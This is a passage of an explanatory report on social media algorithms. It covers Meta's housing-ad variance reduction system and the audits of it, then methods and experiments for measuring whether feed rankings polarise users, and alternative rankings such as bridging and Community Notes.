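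The settlement set targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met every target between May and August 2024. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions and also includes the results from Guidehouse's first report, in 2023.

| Variance | Coverage in first report | Target, summer 2024 | Coverage, summer 2024 |
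|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid, with the department's consent. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms the arithmetic more than the underlying counts. Using artificial data, Guidehouse also found that the results were sensitive to the confidence threshold for assigning someone to a racial group with BISG.

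### An outside test of the remedy

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of advertisements for products and services such as golf, insurance and university courses. The two copies in each pair were identical except that the researchers labelled one as a housing advertisement, which switches the VRS on. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

The VRS greatly reduced racial variance, which was above 10% in all 18 relevant pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. Variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs. These figures may somewhat overstate the system's effect, because the researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements with the VRS on.

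The drawbacks of the correction do not depend on that estimate. With the VRS on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product advertisement, both groups lost exposure. Competition may have differed between the two copies in each pair because they went to separate, randomly drawn audiences. The researchers repeated each test on three audiences to limit this problem.

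Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit advertisements appeared much weaker. The audience for the hair-product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the VRS, 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and 43–44% Black when it was labelled as housing. This test used a single design, so it is better evidence that treatment can differ across the three categories than of how much it usually differs.

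The settlement's terms also left gaps. Upturn (2025), an American organisation that works on technology and civil rights, points out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfect equality, because the variance formula is based on impressions, not people. The coverage measure gives an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that the target for race would have allowed Meta to exempt the largest 19% of advertisements, leaving 79% of impressions uncorrected. They do not claim that Meta did this.

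A simpler method, dividing a $20 budget equally among four campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, reached more people in every group measured than the VRS did for the same money. This shows that the loss of reach under the VRS was not necessary to balance delivery. However, splitting the budget does not guarantee equal impressions, and it requires someone to know or infer each person's group.

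The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The agreement does not require Meta to run the VRS after that date, and neither side appears to have announced whether the system is still in use. The settlement also did not require any correction by political affiliation, so it did not address the higher price of reaching the other party's voters.

### Decisions in the Netherlands and France

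In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. Its French counterpart, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion later that year and classed the practice as indirect discrimination. Both cases drew on test advertisements by the campaign group Global Witness. Neither decision is binding, and Meta said it disagreed with the French one.

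### What an advertiser can check

An advertiser can see how many people an advertisement reached and what it cost, broken down by age, sex and place. The most useful check for a job advertisement is to run a neutral one alongside it with the same audience, budget and goal. If both reach mostly men, the likely cause is competition from other advertisers or the way the audience uses the platform. If only the job advertisement does, the cause is probably its content. If each reaches 1,000 people, 60% of them men for one and 50% for the other, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so even a small trial can detect a large skew.

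The advertiser can then try other pictures or a larger budget and measure again. Optimising for reach instead of clicks may help, but the political advertisements were still skewed with that setting. Employers usually cannot split the budget by sex for American job advertisements because Facebook, to prevent deliberate exclusion, does not let them target these advertisements by sex. An employer that cannot correct the skew on the platform can advertise the job elsewhere as well.

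Checking ad delivery by race or politics is much harder because it takes voter records like those from North Carolina. Few employers have the means to use such records, and many countries do not publish them.

Only the platform can see the bid it placed in each auction, the predicted response, the quality score and any VRS adjustment. An advertiser can therefore discover that women are not seeing a job offer but cannot tell which of these numbers caused it. Imana and colleagues propose giving outside auditors protected access to the outputs that decide the auctions, and letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements.

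## Testing whether a feed divides its users

The experiments with political advertisements measured who saw each message, but not whether it changed anyone's view of the other party. An operator who wants to know whether a feed divides its users has to measure both which posts the ranking shows more of and how those posts affect the people who see them. Both are needed because users may see many hostile posts without changing their opinions, or may change their opinions because of posts that few people would call hostile.

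### Measuring what a ranking shows more of

Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The amplification ratio is people's exposure to some kind of post under the algorithm divided by their exposure to it in the chronological feed. Most studies subtract 1 and report a percentage:

amplification = (exposure under the algorithm / exposure in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

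If 12 of every 100 posts in the ranked feed attack the other party, compared with 8 of every 100 in the chronological feed, the ratio is 1.5 and the amplification is 50%. An amplification of 0% means the ranking does not change the share of attacks, but the feed may still contain many because users may follow accounts that post them.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced this measure. When Twitter began ranking posts in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. The researchers, some of whom worked at Twitter, compared this group with a sample of other users between April and August 2020. They counted how many people saw posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one, while in Germany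 there was no significant difference. The gap was especially wide in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from the ranking than moderate parties did.

Huszár and colleagues found no significant difference in amplification between parties when they measured politicians individually. This is consistent with a difference between parties measured as groups, because politicians share readers. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and both politicians in a party reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed. The ranking doubles every politician's audience to 200. In the first party, both politicians gain the same 100 new readers, so the party reaches 200 people and its amplification is 100%. In the second, they gain different readers, so the party reaches 300 people and its amplification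 is 200%.

The figures probably understate the effect of the ranking. Users in the chronological group still saw posts that other people had found in ranked feeds and shared, which made the two groups' feeds more alike. The researchers also classified posts by the author's party, so they could not tell whether the ranking favoured a politician's attacks over their other posts.

### Asking users about the posts

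For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants read these posts in random order. They rated the emotions each post expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. If a post was political, they also rated its slant, whether its author was hostile to a political side, and how it made them feel about each side.

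The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings varied in the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants rated | Ranked timeline compared with chronological, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger in political posts | +0.75 |
| Strength of political slant | +0.24 |
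| Hostility to a political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The algorithm did slightly better than the chronological timeline at choosing posts that users wanted, but clearly worse at choosing political posts they wanted. This supports Lerman's argument that people react to things they do not value. The two ratings of feeling towards each side are weaker evidence of polarisation, because participants gave them immediately after reading each post and they may reflect a passing reaction. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%).

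Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 posts 1, 0 or −1 for "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the ten highest. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

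The researchers got a better result when they broke ties between posts with the same score by choosing the one without hostility instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile posts without giving readers more from their own side. Both simulations had only about 20 posts to choose from, while a platform could choose from thousands. Because the pool was small and Twitter had selected half of it for engagement, it may have contained few civil posts from the other side.

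In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason for the mismatch. They studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024, using software to label the basic values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between users' own values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans.

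Users mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Their replies followed this pattern much less often, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. X gave predicted replies a large weight at the time, so a user who argued with a post could expect to see more like it. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation experimentally. Their data on individual reactions cover one day and only 149 people.

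### Audits by simulated accounts

Volunteers are expensive, and researchers cannot control the history each one brings. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents instead. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o operated each account according to one of 14 written personas, which the researchers based on census data and a survey of political types. Each account browsed both feeds several times a day, and the model decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

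The table gives the results from more than 200,000 post views. "None" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Kind of post | Per 100 posts in the chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0 | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9 | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5 | None | None | −17.0% |
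| Polarising | 14.0 | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9 | +39.2% | +80.3% | None |

A post counted as polarising if it set groups against each other in a moral conflict, for instance by treating one as a threat to the other. The amplification percentages are relative to the rates in the second column, so a high percentage can reflect a small increase. Toxic posts had the highest amplification but rose only from 3.9 to about 5.4 in every 100. Political posts rose by more than five in every 100, although their amplification was much lower.

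The averages also hide differences between users. The algorithm showed left-leaning accounts more posts from the other side and right-leaning accounts fewer. The increase in toxic posts was concentrated among left-leaning accounts, which an operator could not tell from the third column alone.

Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer, while keeping the persona the same. On average this made little difference. For individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects went in different directions. The same tests would be much harder on human volunteers, because nobody can change a person's apparent age without also changing their behaviour.

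The audit has several weaknesses. All the accounts were new, and the agents chose whom to follow from X's own suggestions, so X had already influenced the baseline chronological feed. The agents were told to react to at least one post in five, probably more often than most people do. They could not reply to posts, so the audit could not test whether arguing with opponents leads X to show more of their posts. The way GPT-4o portrayed conservatives and progressives may also have affected what X's system inferred about each account. The results come from an unusually political month and an older version of the system. According to Li and Gao, the code that X released in January 2026 had an updated prediction model, and the company changed the ranking weights that August.

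### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Measuring a feed's effect on opinion requires real users, because simulated accounts have no political feelings. In the best-known attempt, academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but on neither platform did their political attitudes or affective polarisation change significantly.

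Other experiments in the series gave similar results. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists one in which reshared posts had no detectable effect on beliefs, and another that concluded like-minded sources were common on Facebook but not polarising.

The main criticism of the experiment is that users who kept Meta's algorithm had an unusual version of it for part of the time. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that readers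 could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects users from misinformation.

The original researchers answered in a letter to the journal *Science*. Their paper had already acknowledged that the results might have differed under another ranking system. Courthouse News reports that Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

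By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for about half of the algorithmic feed's measured advantage. During the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 units for every 100. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59 / 0.76 = 78 units, still 22% less than the chronological feed. This is only an indication, because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently.

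It is less clear whether the criticism applies to polarisation, because Bagchi and colleagues measured the news people saw, not their attitudes. The emergency version of Facebook's ranking may have made users no more hostile than the chronological feed did, while the ordinary ranking would have. The experiment cannot rule this out, because nobody in it had the ordinary ranking for the whole period.

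### Switching the algorithm on at X

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had already used it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of switching people to an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one.

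The table shows the change, in percentage points, for people the researchers told to switch feeds, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9, not significant |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0, not significant |
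| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8, not significant |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2, not significant |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. Neither change altered affective polarisation. The combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation shifted by less than 0.01 SD in both groups.

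The two sides may still have moved further apart on issues. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the effect came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If right-leaning users moved further right and left-leaning users stayed where they were, the gap between them grew. An operator who used only a feeling thermometer would have missed this, because neither side felt colder towards the other.

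The researchers attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts that people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also showed more posts from political activists.

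Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never left the chronological feed. People who have used the algorithm for years have already followed accounts they found through it. Turning it off changes the order of posts and removes posts from accounts they don't follow, but they still follow the accounts they found.

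This would also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect on attitudes. It might explain why some experiments that paid people to leave Facebook did have political effects, since leaving also removes the posts from followed accounts.

The evidence for an effect comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, so the ranges in the table are wide. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of them. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to be white. Weighting the sample to correct for such differences did not change the results, but these users may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

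For policy priorities, the effect of the algorithm differs between the two groups by 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5. For the Trump investigations, it differs by 4.5 points, with a margin of about 5.4, so the difference on that question could be due to chance. The difference is clear when all the questions about policy and current events are combined.

The conservative direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. Elon Musk had owned the company for less than a year, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But users of any platform can find accounts through its algorithm and keep following them.

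### Giving each ranking its own users

In all these experiments, people with different feeds used the same platform at the same time. If the ranking encourages politicians to write more attacks, users with a chronological feed see those attacks too, so comparing the two groups does not measure this change. The same is true if the ranking makes a person's friends angrier.

D'Ignazi and colleagues avoided this by building separate copies of a small news site. In 2025 they recruited 1,534 Americans, who chose from lists of ten articles on immigration, vaccination, climate change and gender policy. Each copy received about 250 visits, and each reader's choices changed the list that later readers saw. Half of the copies ranked articles by clicks alone, without personalising the order. The rest fully personalised the order and gave a large boost to articles that people said they would like or share.

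With personalisation and the reward, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side increased by about 20% for both left-leaning and right-leaning readers, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. In the neutral copies, centrist articles averaged position 2.4 in the list. In the other copies, they dropped to 3.9 for left-leaning readers and 5.5 for right-leaning ones.

An earlier experiment with 432 people shows how small tendencies can combine to produce this effect. About half of the readers with extreme views said they would like or share an article after opening it, compared with 30–40% of the others. Readers were also about 9% more likely to click on an article than on an equally appealing one directly below it. Readers with extreme views therefore pushed articles up the list, where more moderate readers clicked on them.

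The experiment tested personalisation and the reward only together. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately in simulations, where personalisation did more to separate left and right than the reward did. The experiment had only three copies for each combination of topic and ranking. The gap between what left and right read did not grow for gender policy. Although the experiment measured only what people read, its design is useful to an operator because it captures how one user's behaviour changes what the next user sees.

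### Choosing a test

Simulated accounts are the best way to test what a feed shows a certain kind of user. They are relatively cheap, and the operator can repeat the same test after every change to the ranking. Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms run them in a closed environment before releasing a new version. The operator should compare the feeds of a few simulated accounts with those of real users who have similar politics, since an account that reacts unrealistically will receive an unrealistic feed.

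Browser extensions record what real people see, and outsiders can use them without the platform's help. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, adapted the amplification ratio for this purpose. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 posts and the feed displays 100 of them, or 10%. If 200 of the posts came from one party's politicians, an even selection would display 20. If the feed displays 30, the amplification is 30 / 20 − 1 = 50%. The main drawback is that few people install these extensions. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey ran the extension at that point, although they were paid extra to do so. It also worked only on desktop computers.

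To find out how a feed affects opinions, a tester has to assign people to feeds at random. A platform can do this directly. Outsiders can pay users to change a setting, or can reorder the feed in the user's browser. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that reordering feeds in the browser changed affective polarisation. The operator should test switching the algorithm on as well as off. New users suit this test best because they have not yet followed accounts that the algorithm suggested.

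Changes in affective polarisation are likely to be small, so the experiment has to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / d)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting a change of 5 points takes about 560 people in each group, and detecting a change of 1 point takes about 14,100. Asking the same people before the experiment reduces the number. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 5,100 in each group are enough to detect a 1-point change.

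A null result means any effect is probably smaller than the margin of error. If the gap grows by 0.5 points with a margin of 1.5, the operator can reasonably exclude an increase of more than 2 points. With a margin of 8 points, the operator could exclude only increases of more than 8.5. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the average, such as a 2-point rise among one party's supporters and a 2-point fall among the other's, so the operator should plan separate results for each side and recruit enough people to make them meaningful.

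Even a precise null result applies only to the change the operator tested. Removing an algorithm for three months cannot show what it did to people in earlier years, or how it changed what politicians and publishers write. To detect effects that spread between users, the operator can assign whole regions or communities to one ranking, so that most of the people a user hears from are under the same ranking. The operator also needs a dated record of every change to the ranking during the test. Outsiders still do not know the exact timing and effects of most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes, so they cannot say which algorithm the 2020 experiment tested on a given day.

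## Changing a feed so that it divides people less

Switching to a chronological feed did not reduce affective polarisation (hostility between political camps) in the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, so researchers have tried rankings designed to reduce it. These rankings move hostile posts down the feed, move posts that both sides value up, add news, or follow what users say they want.

To rank by stated preferences, the operator asks a sample of users whether they want more posts like the one on screen, trains a model to predict the answer for other posts, and adds that prediction to the ranking score. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, this method left attacks on the other side about as common as before. The other methods require labels for the posts themselves, usually produced by a language model.

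### Lowering hostile posts

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment on X, which *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server before displaying it. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
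- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- social distance
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything.

Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in a test of fewer hostile posts and 529 in a test of more, each with its own control group. The treatment groups saw an unaltered feed for three days. In the first test, the extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the second, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

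The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). Because the two effects went in opposite directions, the posts are a more likely cause than chance or the extension itself. But both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be very small.

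Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 in short surveys within the feed, though a survey afterwards found no lasting emotional change. Neither treatment measurably changed time spent, likes or reposts. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and nobody checked whether their feelings lasted beyond the next day.

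### Scoring posts by agreement between sides

Bridging means favouring content that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose that 90% of one side and 10% of the other like one post, while 55% of each side like another. The operator could score them in several ways:

| Score | Liked by 90% and 10% | Liked by 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two sides | 50% | 55% |
| Product of the two sides | 0.09 | 0.30 |
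| Lower of the two sides | 10% | 55% |

The two posts have nearly the same mean, but the second post's product is more than three times as high as the first's. The difference matters more when one side is larger. If the side that loves the first post makes up 70% of users, 66% of all users like it, and a ranking by total likes puts it first. The product and the lower score do not depend on the size of each side.

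Both rules have side effects. A dull post that 30% of each side like has a product of 0.09, the same as the divisive post, and the lower-score rule would rank the dull post higher. Neither rule measures whether a post is true or important.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election campaign. They chose three through a competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves.

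*Uprank Bridging* orders posts and comments by their average score for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracts points for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and for toxicity, such as insults and threats:

score = B − ½P − ½T

where B, P and T are the averages for bridging qualities, divisive rhetoric and toxicity. Suppose a heartfelt but angry post has a B of 0.6, a P of 0.5 and a T of 0.3, while a plainer post has 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The first ranker puts the angry post on top. Under the second, the angry post scores 0.20 and the plainer one 0.35.

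*Diverse Approval* uses the lower-of-two rule. A language model estimates, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post. Posts that score at least 3 for both replace the political posts in the feed. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. *Add News* fills up to 15% of the feed with posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics the user has already seen. Half of these posts come from moderate outlets, a quarter from left-leaning ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

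The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these rankers or to the platforms' own ranking. The experiment ran for six months from September 2024, but three of the rankers started only in October, so people assigned to those had used them for about three months by the final survey in January.

The main measure of affective polarisation, which combined the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankers. The thermometer gap between the parties, about 40 degrees on average, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The margin of error for the thermometer result just includes zero, so the combined measure is stronger evidence.

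In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation, SD | Reported experiences, SD | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015, n.s. | −0.025, n.s. | +0.15, n.s. |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016, n.s. | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020, n.s. | −0.064 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011, n.s. | −0.010, n.s. | −0.51 |
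| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19, n.s. |
| All five | −0.027 | −0.038 | +0.32 |

Individually, only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had a statistically significant effect on polarisation. This does not prove that the others are worse, because the difference between the largest and smallest effects (0.033 SD) is smaller than its margin of error (roughly 0.05). *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* is still the best candidate for a further trial, because it reduced polarisation without measurably worsening users' experiences.

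The index of reported experiences measured whether people said they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something harmful on each platform. Most of its decline came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that bad news and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X, where participants averaged about three minutes a day on their computers. The pooled figure for X may not represent all five rankers, whose separate estimates average only 0.13 minutes. The pooled results for all three platforms are also almost identical to those for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankers alone. Still, the results contradict the assumption that a less divisive feed must reduce use on every platform.

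The researchers found no significant change in most other outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence. General trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100. Participants appeared to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount. If so, the gap narrowed partly because people liked their own side less, which some operators would not consider an improvement.

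Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Drop-out was similar in every group, so it probably did not create the difference between them. But the results come from people willing to keep research software on their computer for months, who may differ from other users.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the platforms' own rankings on their phones, which probably diluted the effect. The sample was also 62% Democratic or leaning that way, but the estimated fall in polarisation was similar for Democrats (0.026 SD) and everyone else (0.032 SD). Reported experiences worsened more among Democrats, so a balanced sample might have shown a slightly smaller decline in reported experiences.

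### How Community Notes uses bridging

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, applies bridging to corrections rather than to the feed. Volunteers write short notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta has adopted X's published algorithm, and YouTube and TikTok have tried similar systems.

X did not always require agreement between sides. Until February 2022, a note needed a "helpful" rating from 84% of its raters, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. The central formula of the system that replaced this rule appears in Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*:

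predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is a baseline, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, fₙ is the note's viewpoint, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, and raters are not asked about their politics. A note appears only if its iₙ is at least 0.40, its fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

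Suppose that 900 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 100 have a viewpoint of −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for all of them. The first note below appeals to the larger group, and the second appeals to both groups.

| Rated helpful by | Share of all raters | iₙ | fₙ | Old rule | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the larger camp, 5% of the smaller | 86% | 0.30 | 0.45 | Shown | Not shown |
| 80% of each camp | 80% | 0.60 | 0 | Not shown | Shown |

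The software also guards against small groups of coordinated raters by pulling a note's iₙ towards zero when it has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that, after allowing for baseline and viewpoint, the average of k ratings must reach about 0.40 × (1 + 9/k). That is 0.76 for a note with 10 ratings and 0.47 for one with 50. Of about 530,000 notes that were still waiting but met the other main conditions, a third had good enough ratings but needed more of them.

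Most notes are never published. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, and that Meta publishes 6%. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that 11.5% of notes reached agreement on publication, with an average delay of 65.7 hours in data from January 2023 to May 2025. The average delays differ partly because the studies cover different notes, and a few very late notes can raise an average considerably.

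Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours before a note appears, compared with a half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts. If reposting keeps halving at that pace, about 87% of a post's reposts have already happened by then. In several studies, visible notes reduced further sharing by about half, but that reduction would apply only to the remaining 13% or so of reposts.

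AI has increased the supply of Community Notes on X, which has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of helpful notes a day rose by 86% within about a year. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at X's parent company, and their own AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026 while using 22% of the ratings. People still decide which notes appear, so their attention is now the scarce resource.

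Reusing notes can save raters' time. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky, a rival network. Nearly half of the matching posts appeared after the note was ready. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule published 35,945 additional notes, which were similar in quality to the notes that only X's rule had published. Notes that both rules published would typically have appeared only 0.9 hours sooner.

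Neither proposal removes the difficulty with political subjects. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, cites evidence that accurate notes are less likely to be rated "helpful" on more polarising subjects, such as a national election. Coverage is therefore weakest on the most polarising subjects. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could also suppress helpful notes.

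Bridging may nevertheless have changed how contributors behave. Bertani and colleagues compared ratings from before and after the 2022 switch. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The study had no control group, and the pool of contributors was growing, so other changes could explain the result. It also did not measure whether ordinary readers felt warmer towards the other side.

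### Whether the effects are too small to matter

A change of 1.5 degrees in a gap of 40 is small. Stray and colleagues point out that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades, so the change amounts to two and a half years of growth. This comparison doesn't mean that a new ranking would produce the same change again every few years.

Other attempts to reduce partisan hostility have had larger immediate effects, averaging 5.4 degrees in a review that Stray and colleagues cite. Most were single sessions, and according to the review, it was doubtful that the benefits would last or that anyone could deliver them to a whole population. A platform, however, can apply a new ranking to every user and leave it running.

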